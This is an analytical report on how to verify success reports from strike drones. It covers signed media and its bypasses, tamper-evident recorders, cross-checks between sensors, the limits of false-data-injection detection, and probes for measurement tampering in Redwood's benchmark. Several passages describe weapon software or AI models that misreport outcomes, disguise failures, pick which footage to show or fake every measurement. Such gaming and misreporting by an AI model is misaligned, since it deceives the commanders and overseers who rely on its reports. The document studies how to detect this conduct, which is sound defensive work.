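Some failures come from weak checking, and the best-studied example is C2PA, an industry standard for signed photos and video. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how, in September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. He disguised the picture as one of the camera's own raw files and brought it in through the multiple-exposure mode. Nikon said it would invalidate the certificates behind such signatures, but the tools for checking signatures didn't look for invalidated certificates by default.

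The problem persisted after Nikon's revocation, which *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates to November 2025. The researchers found that one approved tool still accepted the camera's signature and another rejected it, and neither mentioned the revocation. They could also replace the trusted timestamp on a signed image without detection. On a Pixel 10 Pro, they could change the recorded location because the phone puts GPS data in a part of the file that the signature doesn't cover. The signature on a strike record therefore has to cover both the time and the location.

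Even if all of this were fixed, a harder problem would remain, because a signature only protects the data it is given. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) describes cheap adapters that feed video from a computer into a device as though it came from the camera. Signing software on that device would then put a valid signature on a fabricated scene. Jang proposes having the sensor and processor authenticate each other, number every frame so that old ones can't be reused, and sign inside a protected part of the processor. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid C2PA signature ties the attached information to a key and shows that nobody has changed it since signing, but does not certify that the information is true.

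One possible solution is to prove which software was running. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares an agent's signed log to a logbook written by the crew and proposes adding something closer to a sealed flight recorder. A security chip measures each piece of software as it loads and signs the measurements together with a fresh random number from the checker. The checker then compares the measurements with those of the approved software. In a small experiment, this procedure exposed a changed model measurement, an old answer sent again and a forged outcome. The experiment used an emulated chip, so it shows that the procedure works but not that any real device is secure.

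For a weapon, this would reveal that somebody had loaded an unapproved update, but not that the approved version misreports results. If an army had chosen version C, the software that won its trial by disguising failures, the chip would correctly confirm that the weapon was running version C.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say their log protects entries written before an attacker takes over the machine, but can't guarantee the truth of anything written afterwards. If the weapon's own software might misreport, none of the log has that protection, because that software writes it from take-off. The seals then protect the record only from tampering by people who handle it later. The researchers also don't promise that every event reaches the log. A missing number shows that somebody deleted a frame, but there is no gap in the numbers if the drone never recorded the frame.

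Sealing can still help detect selective transmission. Suppose the camera module hashes every frame and sends all the hashes to the ground, while the drone keeps the full frames until it dives. The drone circles a plywood decoy that looks like a launcher in only 2% of frames, and sends the operator the best one. If the ground station then requests another frame, chosen at random from the list of hashes, there is a 98% chance that it won't look like a launcher. The drone can't substitute a better frame because the hash wouldn't match. This works only if the flight software can't alter frames before the camera hashes them, and it doesn't help if the drone spent the whole flight at an angle that made the decoy look like a launcher.

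### Equipment in the suspect's hands

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency leaves cameras and radiation detectors for long periods in plants run by the people it is checking, and sometimes shares the equipment with them. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, explain that experts who review each design for weaknesses assume that the adversary is the plant's operator, supported by the host country. When people ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the agency's data, Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, reply that without adequate protection "the only valid answer is 'I don't know'". A commander who has only unprotected strike video likewise cannot know whether anyone has tried to tamper with it.

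The agency wants data signed as close to the sensor as possible. Until it is signed, the data must stay inside an enclosure that shows any attempt to open it. The designers of one plant had put the electronics far from the sensors, so several hundred metres of protective conduit had to be retrofitted around the cables. In a drone, signing close to the sensor means signing the picture inside the camera module, before the flight computer receives it. Adding this later would probably mean replacing the camera.

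The agency must approve every software change to shared equipment, and the operator can't open the equipment unless an inspector is present. An army could similarly refuse to let the drone's vendor update the recorder alone. The agency also avoids showing an operator the readings before the operator has declared what the plant holds, because an operator who had seen the readings could adjust the declaration to exploit the error that all measurements contain. For the same reason, a unit should file its strike result before it sees the satellite image. Otherwise, it can claim a kill whenever the image is unclear.

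Data from equipment that the agency doesn't trust can still serve as a consistency check. It seems right to use unsealed drone video the same way, to cast doubt on a report but not to confirm one. Even perfect seals don't prevent tampering with the scene being recorded. Tolk and Zendel assume that the adversary can place shielding or another radiation source near a detector, so that it accurately measures radiation the adversary has altered.

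An inspector can return to a plant to examine its seals, but a one-way drone destroys its own seals, so the inspection has to happen before launch. A proposal for checking nuclear warheads is more useful here. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) suggests that the host prepare several identical copies of a measuring device. The inspector picks one at random for use and takes at least one other home to test. An army could do the same with each delivery of drones. If a vendor had altered 10 recorders out of 100, dismantling 10 at random would catch at least one altered recorder about 67% of the time, assuming the examiners could recognise the alteration. If the vendor had altered all 100, dismantling one would be enough.

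MacArthur and colleagues also reject any "black box", meaning a component that the inspecting side doesn't fully understand. Inspectors can fully understand a recorder that only counts, hashes and signs frames, but not, at present, a neural network that recognises launchers. This is a good reason to build the recorder as a separate component without learned software.

### Sealing the order to fire

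*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) adapted these ideas to weapons, to support a treaty that would ban autonomous decisions to fire but allow remote control. The same drone might fire autonomously or under remote control, depending on its software, and its owner could change the software after an inspection. The paper therefore proposed checking after a particular attack whether a human had ordered it.

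The operator's console would record the video and data on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", named for its publicly open design, would store only the record's hash and the time of the order. A treaty organisation would collect the hashes during inspections without learning anything about tactics from them. A second glass box on the weapon would detect the shot and note its time, since an order can't have caused a shot that came before it.

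Altmann (2024) adds in *Verification Is Possible* that the organisation could ask for the original records months later, at random or when it had doubts, and compare them with the hashes. A weapon that destroys itself would send its data to the control station before the attack, and the station would compute both hashes. This is sensible for the example drone, but the hashes cover only the data that the drone's software sent. Altmann accepts that such weapons need further rules and that nobody has yet systematically studied how states might cheat.

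The proposal is meant to verify human control rather than damage, but it would still be useful in a dispute over a false report because it preserves what the operator saw. US Central Command couldn't establish whether software contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A sealed record of the operator's screen, including any labels software had added, might have shown whether it did.

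### Checking a disputed record

An investigator should begin with the copies of the file, which are easy to lose, and leave the meaning of the scene until last.

| Check, in order | Signs of failure |
| --- | --- |
| Collect the original and every copy | The unit can produce only a trimmed clip or a recording of a screen |
| Compare the hash with one held elsewhere | The hashes differ, or two versions of one entry exist, or nobody outside the unit has a hash |
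| Check the signature and whether its key is still valid, using two tools | The key is unknown or revoked, or the tools disagree |
| Check the order and times of the entries | Frame numbers are missing or repeated, the shot precedes the order, or the times don't fit the ground station's own log |
| Establish which hardware and software made the record | The software differs from the approved version, the chip can't answer a fresh challenge, or drones from the same delivery have broken seals |
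| Examine the picture | Sizes or shadows are wrong, objects vanish, or the video cuts away at the important moment |
| Compare the scene with the claim | The target appears from only one side, the video ends before the effect is visible, or an outside source shows a working launcher |

Knowing which check a record fails helps to locate the cause. If the hash doesn't match, somebody probably changed the file after it was sealed, and the investigator should look at the people and computers that handled it. If every seal is valid but the picture is false, the problem arose before sealing, in the drone or in something feeding its camera. If the picture is genuine but doesn't support the claim, the likely cause is an error, a decoy or a drone that selected which footage to show.

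A failed authenticity check doesn't show that the strike failed. Golaszewski and colleagues found an official image from Arizona that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, apparently because a certificate had expired, though nobody had altered the file. *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance by the US National Security Agency and Australian, Canadian and British partners, likewise advises against automatically distrusting media that carry no signed history. Jamming can easily leave gaps in a sequence of frames. The strike should then count as unverified, and the investigator should check whether gaps are more common after strikes that independent sources later show to have failed. Jamming alone would rarely produce that pattern, unless it also caused the misses.

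## Checking several sensors against one another

An authentic recording can still place a strike in the wrong spot or show the wrong object. Other sensors that observed the same event can expose such mistakes, because their readings must be physically consistent. If a camera films an explosion a kilometre away, a microphone beside it should record the bang about three seconds later, and silence at that point would need an explanation.

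Control engineers have turned this idea into a routine calculation. They use a model of the system to predict what each sensor should read, then subtract the prediction from the actual reading to get a difference called the residual. Sensor readings always contain small errors, so the engineers raise an alarm only when the residual is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Two reports of one impact point

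Suppose the example drone reports hitting a certain point on a road. Its standard error, the typical size of its position error, is 5 metres. A companion drone overhead, with a standard error of 10 metres, places the impact 45 metres further along the road. If the two drones err independently, the difference between their reports has a variance of 5² + 10² = 125. Dividing the squared difference, 45² = 2025, by this variance gives 16.2. If neither report is falsified, this ratio exceeds 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time. An analyst who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore set the threshold at 3.84, and these two reports would trigger the alarm.

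*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) describes the general version of this check, which grid operators use to find faulty meters. It assumes that the readings z depend on the unknown state x through z = Hx + e, where H is a known table of numbers and e is random error. The operator finds the state that best fits the readings, divides each residual by its meter's standard error, squares the results and adds them up. If the errors follow a bell curve, the total follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, where m is the number of readings and n the number of unknowns. The impact example has two readings and one unknown, the position along the road, so it has one degree of freedom, and the general formula again gives 16.2.

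The absence of an alarm is only limited evidence that the weapon's report is accurate. With these two drones, the alarm sounds only when the reports differ by about 22 metres or more. If the weapon shifted its reported impact by 15 metres, which could be enough to make a miss look like a hit, the test would detect the shift only about 27% of the time.

The result also depends on the standard errors the analyst assumes. If the weapon reported its standard error as 25 metres instead of 5, and the analyst used that figure, the ratio would fall to 2025/725, or 2.8, and the check would not raise an alarm. The analyst should therefore take the standard errors from trials and ignore any that the weapon supplies.

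The most serious weakness is a shared reference. Suppose the companion drone has no position fix of its own. It measures its distance and direction from the weapon and adds these to the position that the weapon transmits. If that position is wrong by 45 metres, both impact reports shift by 45 metres in the same direction. Subtracting one report from the other cancels the shift, so the ratio stays as small as it would be if both reports were right.

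Park and Yoo (2026) simulated this failure in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*. Their drones compare the positions they get from navigation satellites with the distances they measure between one another. An attacker slowly shifts every drone's reported position by the same amount, so the distances between those positions still match the measured ones. One published detector that relies on such comparisons flagged the shift only 1.7% of the time, below its 5% false-alarm rate.

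Giving some of the drones a trusted position reference that did not depend on satellites restored detection and let the swarm estimate its position with a median error of 0.39 metres after the attacker had shifted it by about 10 metres. A separate monitor that compared each drone's satellite position with its own motion sensors detected the shift in all 20 runs at every speed tested, but raised one false alarm in 10 normal runs. The autopilot's built-in check never raised an alarm. All these results come from simulation, without radio equipment or real drones.

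An outside reference can also drift. Park and Yoo derive the slowest steady shift that a simple detector can notice. Their formula implies that if the reference might drift 10 metres during a flight, an attacker can hide a shift of up to about 20 metres. The detector has to tolerate 10 metres of ordinary drift, and in the worst case the reference drifts 10 metres in the attacker's direction, which hides another 10 metres. Random noise makes the hidden shift somewhat larger. A detector that looks for the moment when the shift begins can do better, unless the drift and the attack start together.

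### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

Aircraft receivers use the same test to check navigation satellites, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Each satellite gives the receiver a distance. The receiver has to find four unknowns, which are its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Navipedia's *RAIM* (2011), an article in an online encyclopedia of satellite navigation, explains how many satellites this takes:

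- With four satellites, the receiver can calculate its position but has no spare reading to check it with.
- With five, it can detect that one distance doesn't fit. If it drops the suspect satellite, it is back to four and can't confirm the new position.
- With six or more, it can identify the faulty satellite, drop it and still check the rest.

A GPS failure occurs about once in 10,000 hours, but some flight operations require that undetected failures occur no more than once in 10 million hours. For those operations, the monitoring can miss no more than about one failure in a thousand.

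Joerger and Pervan (2016), in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, set the alarm threshold by how many false alarms the users will accept. They then calculate the danger from the worst possible fault instead of a typical one. This approach is also useful against tampering, since software that learns from a score will tend to find the errors that the test misses. They also show that excluding a suspect reading lets the aircraft continue its approach but adds a risk, because the receiver will sometimes exclude a good reading and keep the bad one.

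One of their illustrations has three sensors that measure a single quantity, and the impact example can be extended to three in the same way. Suppose a ground radar with a standard error of 10 metres places the impact 41 metres from the weapon's reported point. The chi-square total for all three reports is 24.7, well above the threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom. The ratio is only 0.08 without the weapon's report, but 13.4 without the companion's and 16.2 without the radar's, so the weapon's report is the one that doesn't fit. This reasoning fails if the radar and the companion drone share an error, for example because both their readings are converted into coordinates using the same faulty map.

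RAIM usually assumes that only one satellite fails at a time, an assumption that becomes doubtful as more satellites come into view. *Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and Zhang, 2025) presents a test that handles several simultaneous faults, as well as errors that don't follow a bell curve. The test is useful for ordinary failures, but any such test works only if there are enough sound readings to compare with the bad ones.

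### False readings that fit together

A shared position reference is one case of a general problem. Liu and colleagues proved that false data leave the residual unchanged if they match what a different state of the world would have produced. The attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, where H converts a state into predicted readings. The best-fitting state then moves by c and the predicted readings move by Hc, so the difference between the actual and predicted readings stays the same. In the impact example, c is 45 metres and the attacker adds 45 metres to both reports.

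An attacker can defeat this check without controlling most of the sensors. Liu and colleagues show that when m readings are used to estimate n unknowns, an attacker who can alter more than m − n readings can always find a change that the test misses. A receiver with six satellites and four unknowns has m − n = 2, so an attacker who controls any three signals can create some false position or clock error. In a simulated power grid with 1,122 meters, changing 10 was usually enough to give one chosen quantity a specific false value.

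The result applies to linear equations, and the attacker has to know H and reach the right meters. An experienced operator might also notice something odd that the test ignores. Later work has weakened the first two conditions, linearity and knowledge of H. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that the limit also holds for nonlinear power-grid equations. An attacker can find suitable false readings from past measurements and the general form of the equations, without the details of the particular grid. Any residual test measures only how far the readings are from a physically possible set, so false readings that are physically possible pass. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated matching false signals from a road vehicle's camera and laser scanner and found that they could mislead software that combines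 the two.

On a weapon, one program may process the camera, motion sensor and radar data before any of it reaches the radio. That program could send false readings that agree with one another. It is unknown whether any existing weapon software could learn to do this. A single reading from outside the weapon makes this harder to do, because the false readings must also match a number that the software can't change.

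*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes watermarking as the standard defense against false data injection. The monitor adds a small secret signal to the system's inputs and checks that the sensors respond to it. The monitor must therefore control an input, not just read the sensors. For a strike, the companion drone could flash an infrared lamp at the target in an unpredictable pattern, which the weapon's infrared camera should record. Old frames would lack the pattern, but software that could edit live frames might preserve the flashes and change something else.

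### How many corrupted sensors are too many

Detecting a false reading is easier than recovering the truth from the other readings. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that the truth can be recovered only if fewer than half the sensors are corrupted. If three of six sensors indicate a hit on the launcher and three indicate an explosion in the next field, either group could be false.

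Even this limit assumes the best case, in which any single sensor, observed for long enough, would reveal the whole state. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) gives the rule for weaker sensors. If θ is the smallest number such that any θ sensors can determine the state, a system with p sensors can tolerate k corrupted ones only when k < (p − θ + 1)/2. With five sensors and θ = 2, the system can tolerate only one. Sensors observing a strike are likely to be weaker still, since a microphone may record when a warhead exploded but reveal almost nothing about where.

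The count also has to be of things that can fail separately, so ten cameras that feed one computer count as roughly one sensor.

Fawzi and colleagues assume a linear system whose behaviour is known, and a fixed set of corrupted sensors that can report anything. An explosion isn't a linear system, so the theorem can offer guidance for a strike but doesn't guarantee the result. Other researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions, for instance by allowing for noise, but the answer is then approximate.

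Liu (2025), a different Liu from the power-grid study, appears to break the limit in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, recovering the correct state in an example where four of six sensors are corrupted. The method calculates the state from each sensor separately and looks for matching answers. The two uncorrupted sensors gave the same answer, while the four corrupted ones gave four different answers. If just two of the corrupted sensors had given the same false state, there would have been a tie. The method therefore works against uncoordinated false readings, but the old limit still holds when one program writes them all. The October 2026 survey *Sparsity in control problems* also states that recovery is impossible when more than half the sensors are under attack. It lists nonlinear systems as an unsolved problem for methods that work in real time.

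*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes a way to keep every state that is consistent with the data, so an analyst does not have to choose one arbitrarily when too many sensors might be corrupted. After a disputed strike, the record would list both "hit the launcher" and "hit the field 45 metres away" until more evidence arrived. Protecting a few sensors better also helps. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) describes an algorithm that chooses which sensors to protect so that an attacker has to corrupt more of the others.

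### What should match in a strike

Six sources of data can be compared in 15 pairs: visible video, infrared, radar, inertial data (the drone's own measurements of acceleration and rotation), sound or ground tremor, and a second viewpoint. Each pair has a physical relation that should hold both when the drone confirms its target and when it reports a result, except that relations involving an explosion apply only after it.

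| Pair | What should match | Over what time | Innocent causes of a mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible video, infrared | A flash or fire appears in the same place, and burnt metal then cools gradually | One frame for a flash, minutes to hours for cooling | Smoke blocks visible light more than infrared; sunlight heats metal |
| Visible video, radar | The object's position, size and speed | About a second | Coarse radar resolution; reflections from a fence |
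| Visible video, inertial data | The ground moves across the picture as the drone's turns and accelerations predict | Frame by frame, for a few seconds | Blur; snow or water without landmarks; inertial drift |
| Visible video, sound or tremor | The bang follows the flash after the travel time | Seconds | Wind; echoes; another explosion nearby |
| Visible video, second viewpoint | Lines of sight to the object cross at one point | The same instant if it moves, minutes if it doesn't | A wall hides one side; poor camera calibration |
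| Infrared, radar | A warm moving vehicle follows the radar track | Seconds | A cold engine; hot ground; two vehicles close together |
| Infrared, inertial data | Warm landmarks move across the picture as the drone's motion predicts | Frame by frame, for a few seconds | Ground and objects at the same temperature near dawn or dusk; inertial drift |
| Infrared, sound or tremor | The bang follows the heat flash after the travel time | Seconds | A buried explosion that shows little heat; gunfire |
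| Infrared, second viewpoint | Hot spots have the same map position and cool together | Minutes | Armour hides an engine fire from one side |
| Radar, inertial data | The closing speed on radar fits the speed calculated from the accelerations | Fractions of a second, throughout the dive | A moving target; stray reflections; inertial drift |
| Radar, sound or tremor | The weapon's track ends where and when the explosion occurred | Seconds | A hill hides the end of the track; echoes |
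| Radar, second viewpoint | The radar position lies on the camera's line of sight | The same instant | Clocks that disagree; poor calibration |
| Inertial data, sound or tremor | The bang follows the drone's sudden stop, after the fuze delay and the travel time | Milliseconds for the fuze, seconds for the sound | The explosion destroys the radio before it sends the stop; soft ground muffles the impact |
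| Inertial data, second viewpoint | The filmed flight path fits the path calculated from the accelerations | The whole dive | Inertial drift; the camera loses the drone against dark ground |
| Sound or tremor, second viewpoint | Smoke rises in the direction of the bang | Seconds to minutes | Wind moves the smoke; the camera arrives late |

The times matter because some relations between sensor readings last only briefly. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists inertial and visual checks among the defences against false satellite signals, but notes that positions calculated from inertial data drift and that cameras need features to follow. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the calculated position is wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 1,800 metres after ten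 minutes. Inertial data can therefore check the last seconds of a dive quite well, but not where the drone was after a long search.

A relation may also be good for checking one thing and poor for checking another. Sound travels at about 343 metres a second, so moving an explosion 45 metres directly away from a microphone delays the bang by 0.13 seconds. Over a kilometre, a wind of 10 metres a second changes the arrival time by about 0.08 seconds. One microphone is therefore a poor check on the impact point, but a much better check on whether the warhead exploded, because if the weapon reports a dud as an explosion, the microphone should record no bang at the expected time.

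### Agreement on the place and on the object

Most of these relations concern where and when something happened. If radar, infrared and two cameras all place an object within three metres of the same point, an object is very probably there. It could be a launcher, a plywood copy of one with a heater inside, or a farm lorry.

To check what the object is, the sensors have to measure properties that differ between a launcher and its likely substitutes. Radar might show whether there is metal under the painted surface, infrared might show whether the heat comes from where a real engine sits, and a side view might show whether the vehicle has wheels. Even then, the analyst needs to know what readings a good decoy would give. If two recognition programs learned from the same pictures, their agreement on a label adds little. Software that combines sensors may report 95% confidence because the sensors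 agree closely about the object's position, and an operator can easily misread that as 95% confidence that it is a launcher. The operator's screen should therefore show what a high confidence score refers to.

The same distinction applies after the strike. A flash, a bang and a hot spot at the right coordinates are good evidence that the warhead exploded there. But if such explosions disable the launcher only 70% of the time, three more sensors confirming the explosion can't raise the result above PROBABLE. For that, the analyst needs evidence about the launcher after the strike, such as whether it moves, transmits or fires.

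### What to do with a contradiction

If sensor readings conflict before a strike, the operator should hold the strike. There is no time for discussion during a drone's final dive, so its designers have to decide beforehand which conflicts make it abort. If readings conflict after a strike, the assessor should lower the confidence label and keep the launcher on the target list. If they conflict over whether the weapon hit the target at all, POSSIBLE seems the right label, for the same reason US assessors use it when only a mission report supports an airburst.

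Averaging readings that disagree can give a location that no sensor reported. In the impact example, an average weighted by the stated errors puts the explosion 9 metres from the point the weapon reported and 36 metres from the point its companion drone reported. Dropping whichever sensor disagrees is no better when the weapon's software chooses which one to drop. The ground station should compare the separate readings itself, because software that can misreport an impact could also falsely report that all its sensors agreed.

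According to *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), when a camera and a radar disagree at one moment, that may not show which is faulty, but their consistency over time can provide more evidence. If a vehicle jumps 45 metres between two video frames while its radar track stays smooth, that suggests a problem with the video. Comparing the two over time can't settle the matter if someone has falsified both. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) recommends either hardware that proves a sensor's output is untampered, or additional kinds of sensor that an attacker would have to defeat separately.

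An alarm also doesn't prove that a report is false. Suppose one report in 100 contains a 45-metre error. At the 5% threshold, 10,000 reports would produce about 98 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only one alarm in six would be correct. Running all 15 comparisons would add more false alarms. If the comparisons were independent, more than half of accurately reported strikes would set off at least one. Dividing the 5% among the 15 comparisons raises the threshold for each from 3.84 to about 8.6. The impact test alone would then produce about 86 correct alarms and 33 false ones, but the smallest difference it could detect would grow from 22 to 33 metres.

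Whatever the threshold, the unit should keep the raw readings from every sensor, with their times and calibration data, before any software combines or corrects them. A combined track can hide the disagreement that set off the alarm, and the separate readings can't be recovered from it. The stored contradictions can later help train a detector, once someone has established what happened in each case. Meanwhile, the assessor should ask for an independent source that covers both reported impact points. More data from the weapon may explain an innocent mismatch, such as a clock that ran two seconds slow, but the assessor needs other evidence to determine whether the enemy or the weapon caused the contradiction.

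## Training a detector on strikes whose outcome is known

With enough records of strikes whose outcomes have been independently checked, an army could train software to recognise false success reports, then run it on strikes that nobody has checked. AI researchers have tested the idea on artificial data since 2023, with mixed results. No known public test has used reports from a real weapon.

### Why the model can't just be asked

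A model that accurately predicts what a satellite will photograph after a strike may have to compute whether the launcher survived. If so, some of its activations, the numbers it computes internally, will track the launcher's condition. Engineers could add a small network, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, that takes the model's activations and answers "Is the launcher destroyed?" They would train it on strikes that inspectors had examined, rewarding answers that matched the inspectors' findings.

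If the inspectors were right about all 1,000 training strikes, two different kinds of reporter would get every one right. A direct translator finds the activations that represent the launcher and turns them into an answer. A human simulator uses the activations to work out what a person would conclude from the available evidence, and reports that. Their answers differ only on strikes where the evidence would fool a person, which are the strikes the commander wanted a reporter for. For example, every camera might show a fire that is actually burning beside an intact launcher.

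Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, and records with errors make the problem worse. If the inspectors were wrong about 10 of the 1,000 strikes, the human simulator repeats their mistakes and matches all 1,000 records, while the direct translator matches 990. Training then favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to prevent this, such as penalising the simulator for being complicated or slow, and for each they described circumstances in which training could still favour it.

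The Alignment Research Center was looking for worst cases, but it also proposes easier toy problems, such as a small grid world with two cameras and a pressure plate. It sees little reason why it would be easier for a network to simulate a person's answers there than to translate its own knowledge directly into answers, so ordinary training should work on these problems. It is unclear whether a strike is closer to the grid world or to the worst case.

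Asking a large language model directly runs into a similar difficulty. Roger and colleagues accept that this would solve at least some of their own test problems, but they expect it to become unreliable once models can extract more from the data than people can. These models were trained on text that contains no answers requiring superhuman understanding, so a model's answer about the diamond will probably match what people would believe.

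### Four artificial datasets

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the first experiments on this problem in 2023, using a benchmark they built. Each case has a text describing some events, several yes-or-no measurements, and the ground truth. The measurements always match the ground truth in the trusted set but may not in the untrusted set, and the detector never gets the ground truth for untrusted cases during training. When every measurement is positive, the case is a real positive if the success happened and a fake positive if it did not.

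| Dataset | What counts as success | Measurements | Trusted set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | A "diamond" is still in a list after a short program has run | The list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents | Programs built only from simple steps |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transaction records | Stories in very simple English |
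| Text properties | A passage meets the last condition on a list | Whether a rewritten version contains positive emotions, predictions or a film reference | Texts with a restricted set of conditions |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | The results of 5 to 10 tests | Programs of four lines or fewer |

The vault programs come from 29 easy and 76 hard templates. One part of each program protects the diamond and another tries to steal it. In a typical fake positive, the thief removes the diamond and leaves a rock of equal hardness, while earlier code has replaced the shine reading and the printed contents with fixed false values. The training data has 5,000 trusted cases, half of them positive, and 20,000 untrusted ones. The untrusted cases divide as follows:

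- 8,000 real positives (40%)
- 2,000 fake positives (10%)
- 7,000 cases in which every measurement is negative (35%)
- 3,000 cases in which the measurements disagree (15%)

The other datasets are stranger or harder. OpenAI's GPT-4 supplies the labels for the stories, both for what the auditor would find and for whether the money is really there. In some stories, outside hackers try to make a successful AI look like a failure. Roger and colleagues call the text-properties task very convoluted, and only 2% of its 5,313 training cases are fake positives, which leaves a detector few to learn from. The programs in the last dataset are the most realistic, but the models had difficulty predicting even the test results.

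Roger and colleagues score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake positive. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. They also train one detector on the ground truth, which nobody would have in practice, and use its score as a ceiling for the others.

### How the techniques work

All of the probing techniques start with a language model trained to predict the measurements from the text. The researchers then add a probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, and train only the probe. The simplest probe is trained to predict success on the trusted set, in the hope that it will respond to the real outcome in untrusted cases. Two baselines use no probe. One trains the whole model on only the trusted set, and the other uses the measurement predictor's confidence that every measurement will be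 positive.

Probing for evidence of tampering did best on most of the datasets. A failed attempt at tampering often leaves measurements that disagree, whereas an honest failure to protect the diamond usually leaves measurements that are all negative. Cases with contradictory measurements can therefore serve as examples of tampering without anyone having to label them. In the vault data, the researchers train the probe to separate the 5,000 trusted cases from the 3,000 with contradictions. They leave out the 10,000 untrusted cases in which every measurement is positive, then use the probe to rank cases of that kind. If successful tampering resembles failed tampering inside the model, the fake positives should get more suspicious scores than the real ones.

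The other techniques rest on different guesses about the model:

- **Dirtiness probing** trains a probe to separate the trusted positives from all the untrusted positives, real and fake. It works if the fake ones look less like the trusted cases than the real ones do.
- **Probing after concept erasure** first removes from the activations the direction that best indicates whether all the measurements are positive. Real and fake positives are alike in that respect, so a probe that then learns from trusted cases has to use something else, perhaps the true outcome.
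- **Exclusion fine-tuning** retrains the model itself. It keeps training the predictions of the separate measurements, but stops training the overall "all positive" prediction on untrusted cases where everything is positive. The hope is that the overall prediction will come to depend on the diamond and not on signs that someone has faked each reading.

### What the techniques achieved

On the vault data, all four techniques beat the baselines. The evidence-of-tampering probe reached an AUROC of 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The theory behind exclusion fine-tuning may have little to do with its result, because one part of the procedure alone reached 0.90.

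Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close these results came to the ceiling. In discussing the vault results, they write that no technique came close, but in their summary table they list four as close, and in their conclusions they write that the techniques almost matched it. They are also inconsistent about the stories, where their results section puts every technique well short of a nearly perfect ceiling. The paper gives the ceiling's score only in a chart, without a number, but no AUROC can exceed 1, so the best vault probe, at 0.93, was at most 0.07 below it. Whether that is close depends on the use. A probe at 0.93 misorders 7% of pairs, and a ceiling of 0.99 would misorder 1%, so the gap could mean seven times as many mistakes. Anyone who cites the benchmark as proof that detection nearly works should cite the 0.93 and leave out the comparison with the ceiling.

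All three of the more elaborate probes beat the baselines on the stories, but exclusion fine-tuning did badly. Some probes that learned only from the trusted set scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank the fakes above the real successes. The evidence-of-tampering probe also did best on text properties, though well below the ceiling. No method beat the simplest baselines on function correctness.

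That last failure is probably the most relevant one for weapons. In the vault, contradictory measurements are strong evidence of tampering. A program with an ordinary bug will often pass some tests and fail others, so contradictory test results mostly reflect such bugs. Strikes look more like the programs, because a dud warhead produces an impact signal but no fire, and smoke can hide a burning launcher from one camera but not another. A probe trained on such contradictions may learn to recognise duds and smoke instead of tampering.

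The vault test was also easier than it looks, because the researchers removed every case in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive anyway. These cases made up about half of the generated data. Weapons could produce many of them. If a drone's ground software records "destroyed" whenever the link goes dead, it does so after real kills too. Those reports are true by luck, and a detector that looks for interference could reasonably flag them. Those flags are fine for someone who wants to remove the incentive to tamper, but they would be false alarms for an analyst counting surviving launchers.

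One variation added a note to each story stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The best probe then stopped working, apparently because it had learned to predict whether the auditor would notice something instead of whether anything was wrong, much as a human simulator would. Training a whole model from scratch on the same contradictions worked much better, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 for some versions.

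Other variations were more encouraging. Each version of the vault data left out a quarter of the hard templates, and the techniques did about as well on programs built from the omitted templates as on programs built from familiar ones. A detector may therefore catch a kind of tampering missing from its training data, at least if the new kind resembles those it was trained on. The researchers did not test any technique against an AI that had an incentive to avoid detection.

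### Anomaly detection and later probes

The Alignment Research Center suggests asking whether a result came about for the normal reason. For example, a diamond normally looks the same from one video frame to the next because the cameras are recording the same stable object. If a thief swaps in a replica, the frames still look the same, but for a different reason. The Center calls the approach mechanistic anomaly detection because it looks for something unusual in how a model arrives at its prediction rather than in the input. The model may process an ordinary-looking strike in an unusual way, or an odd-looking one in the usual way.

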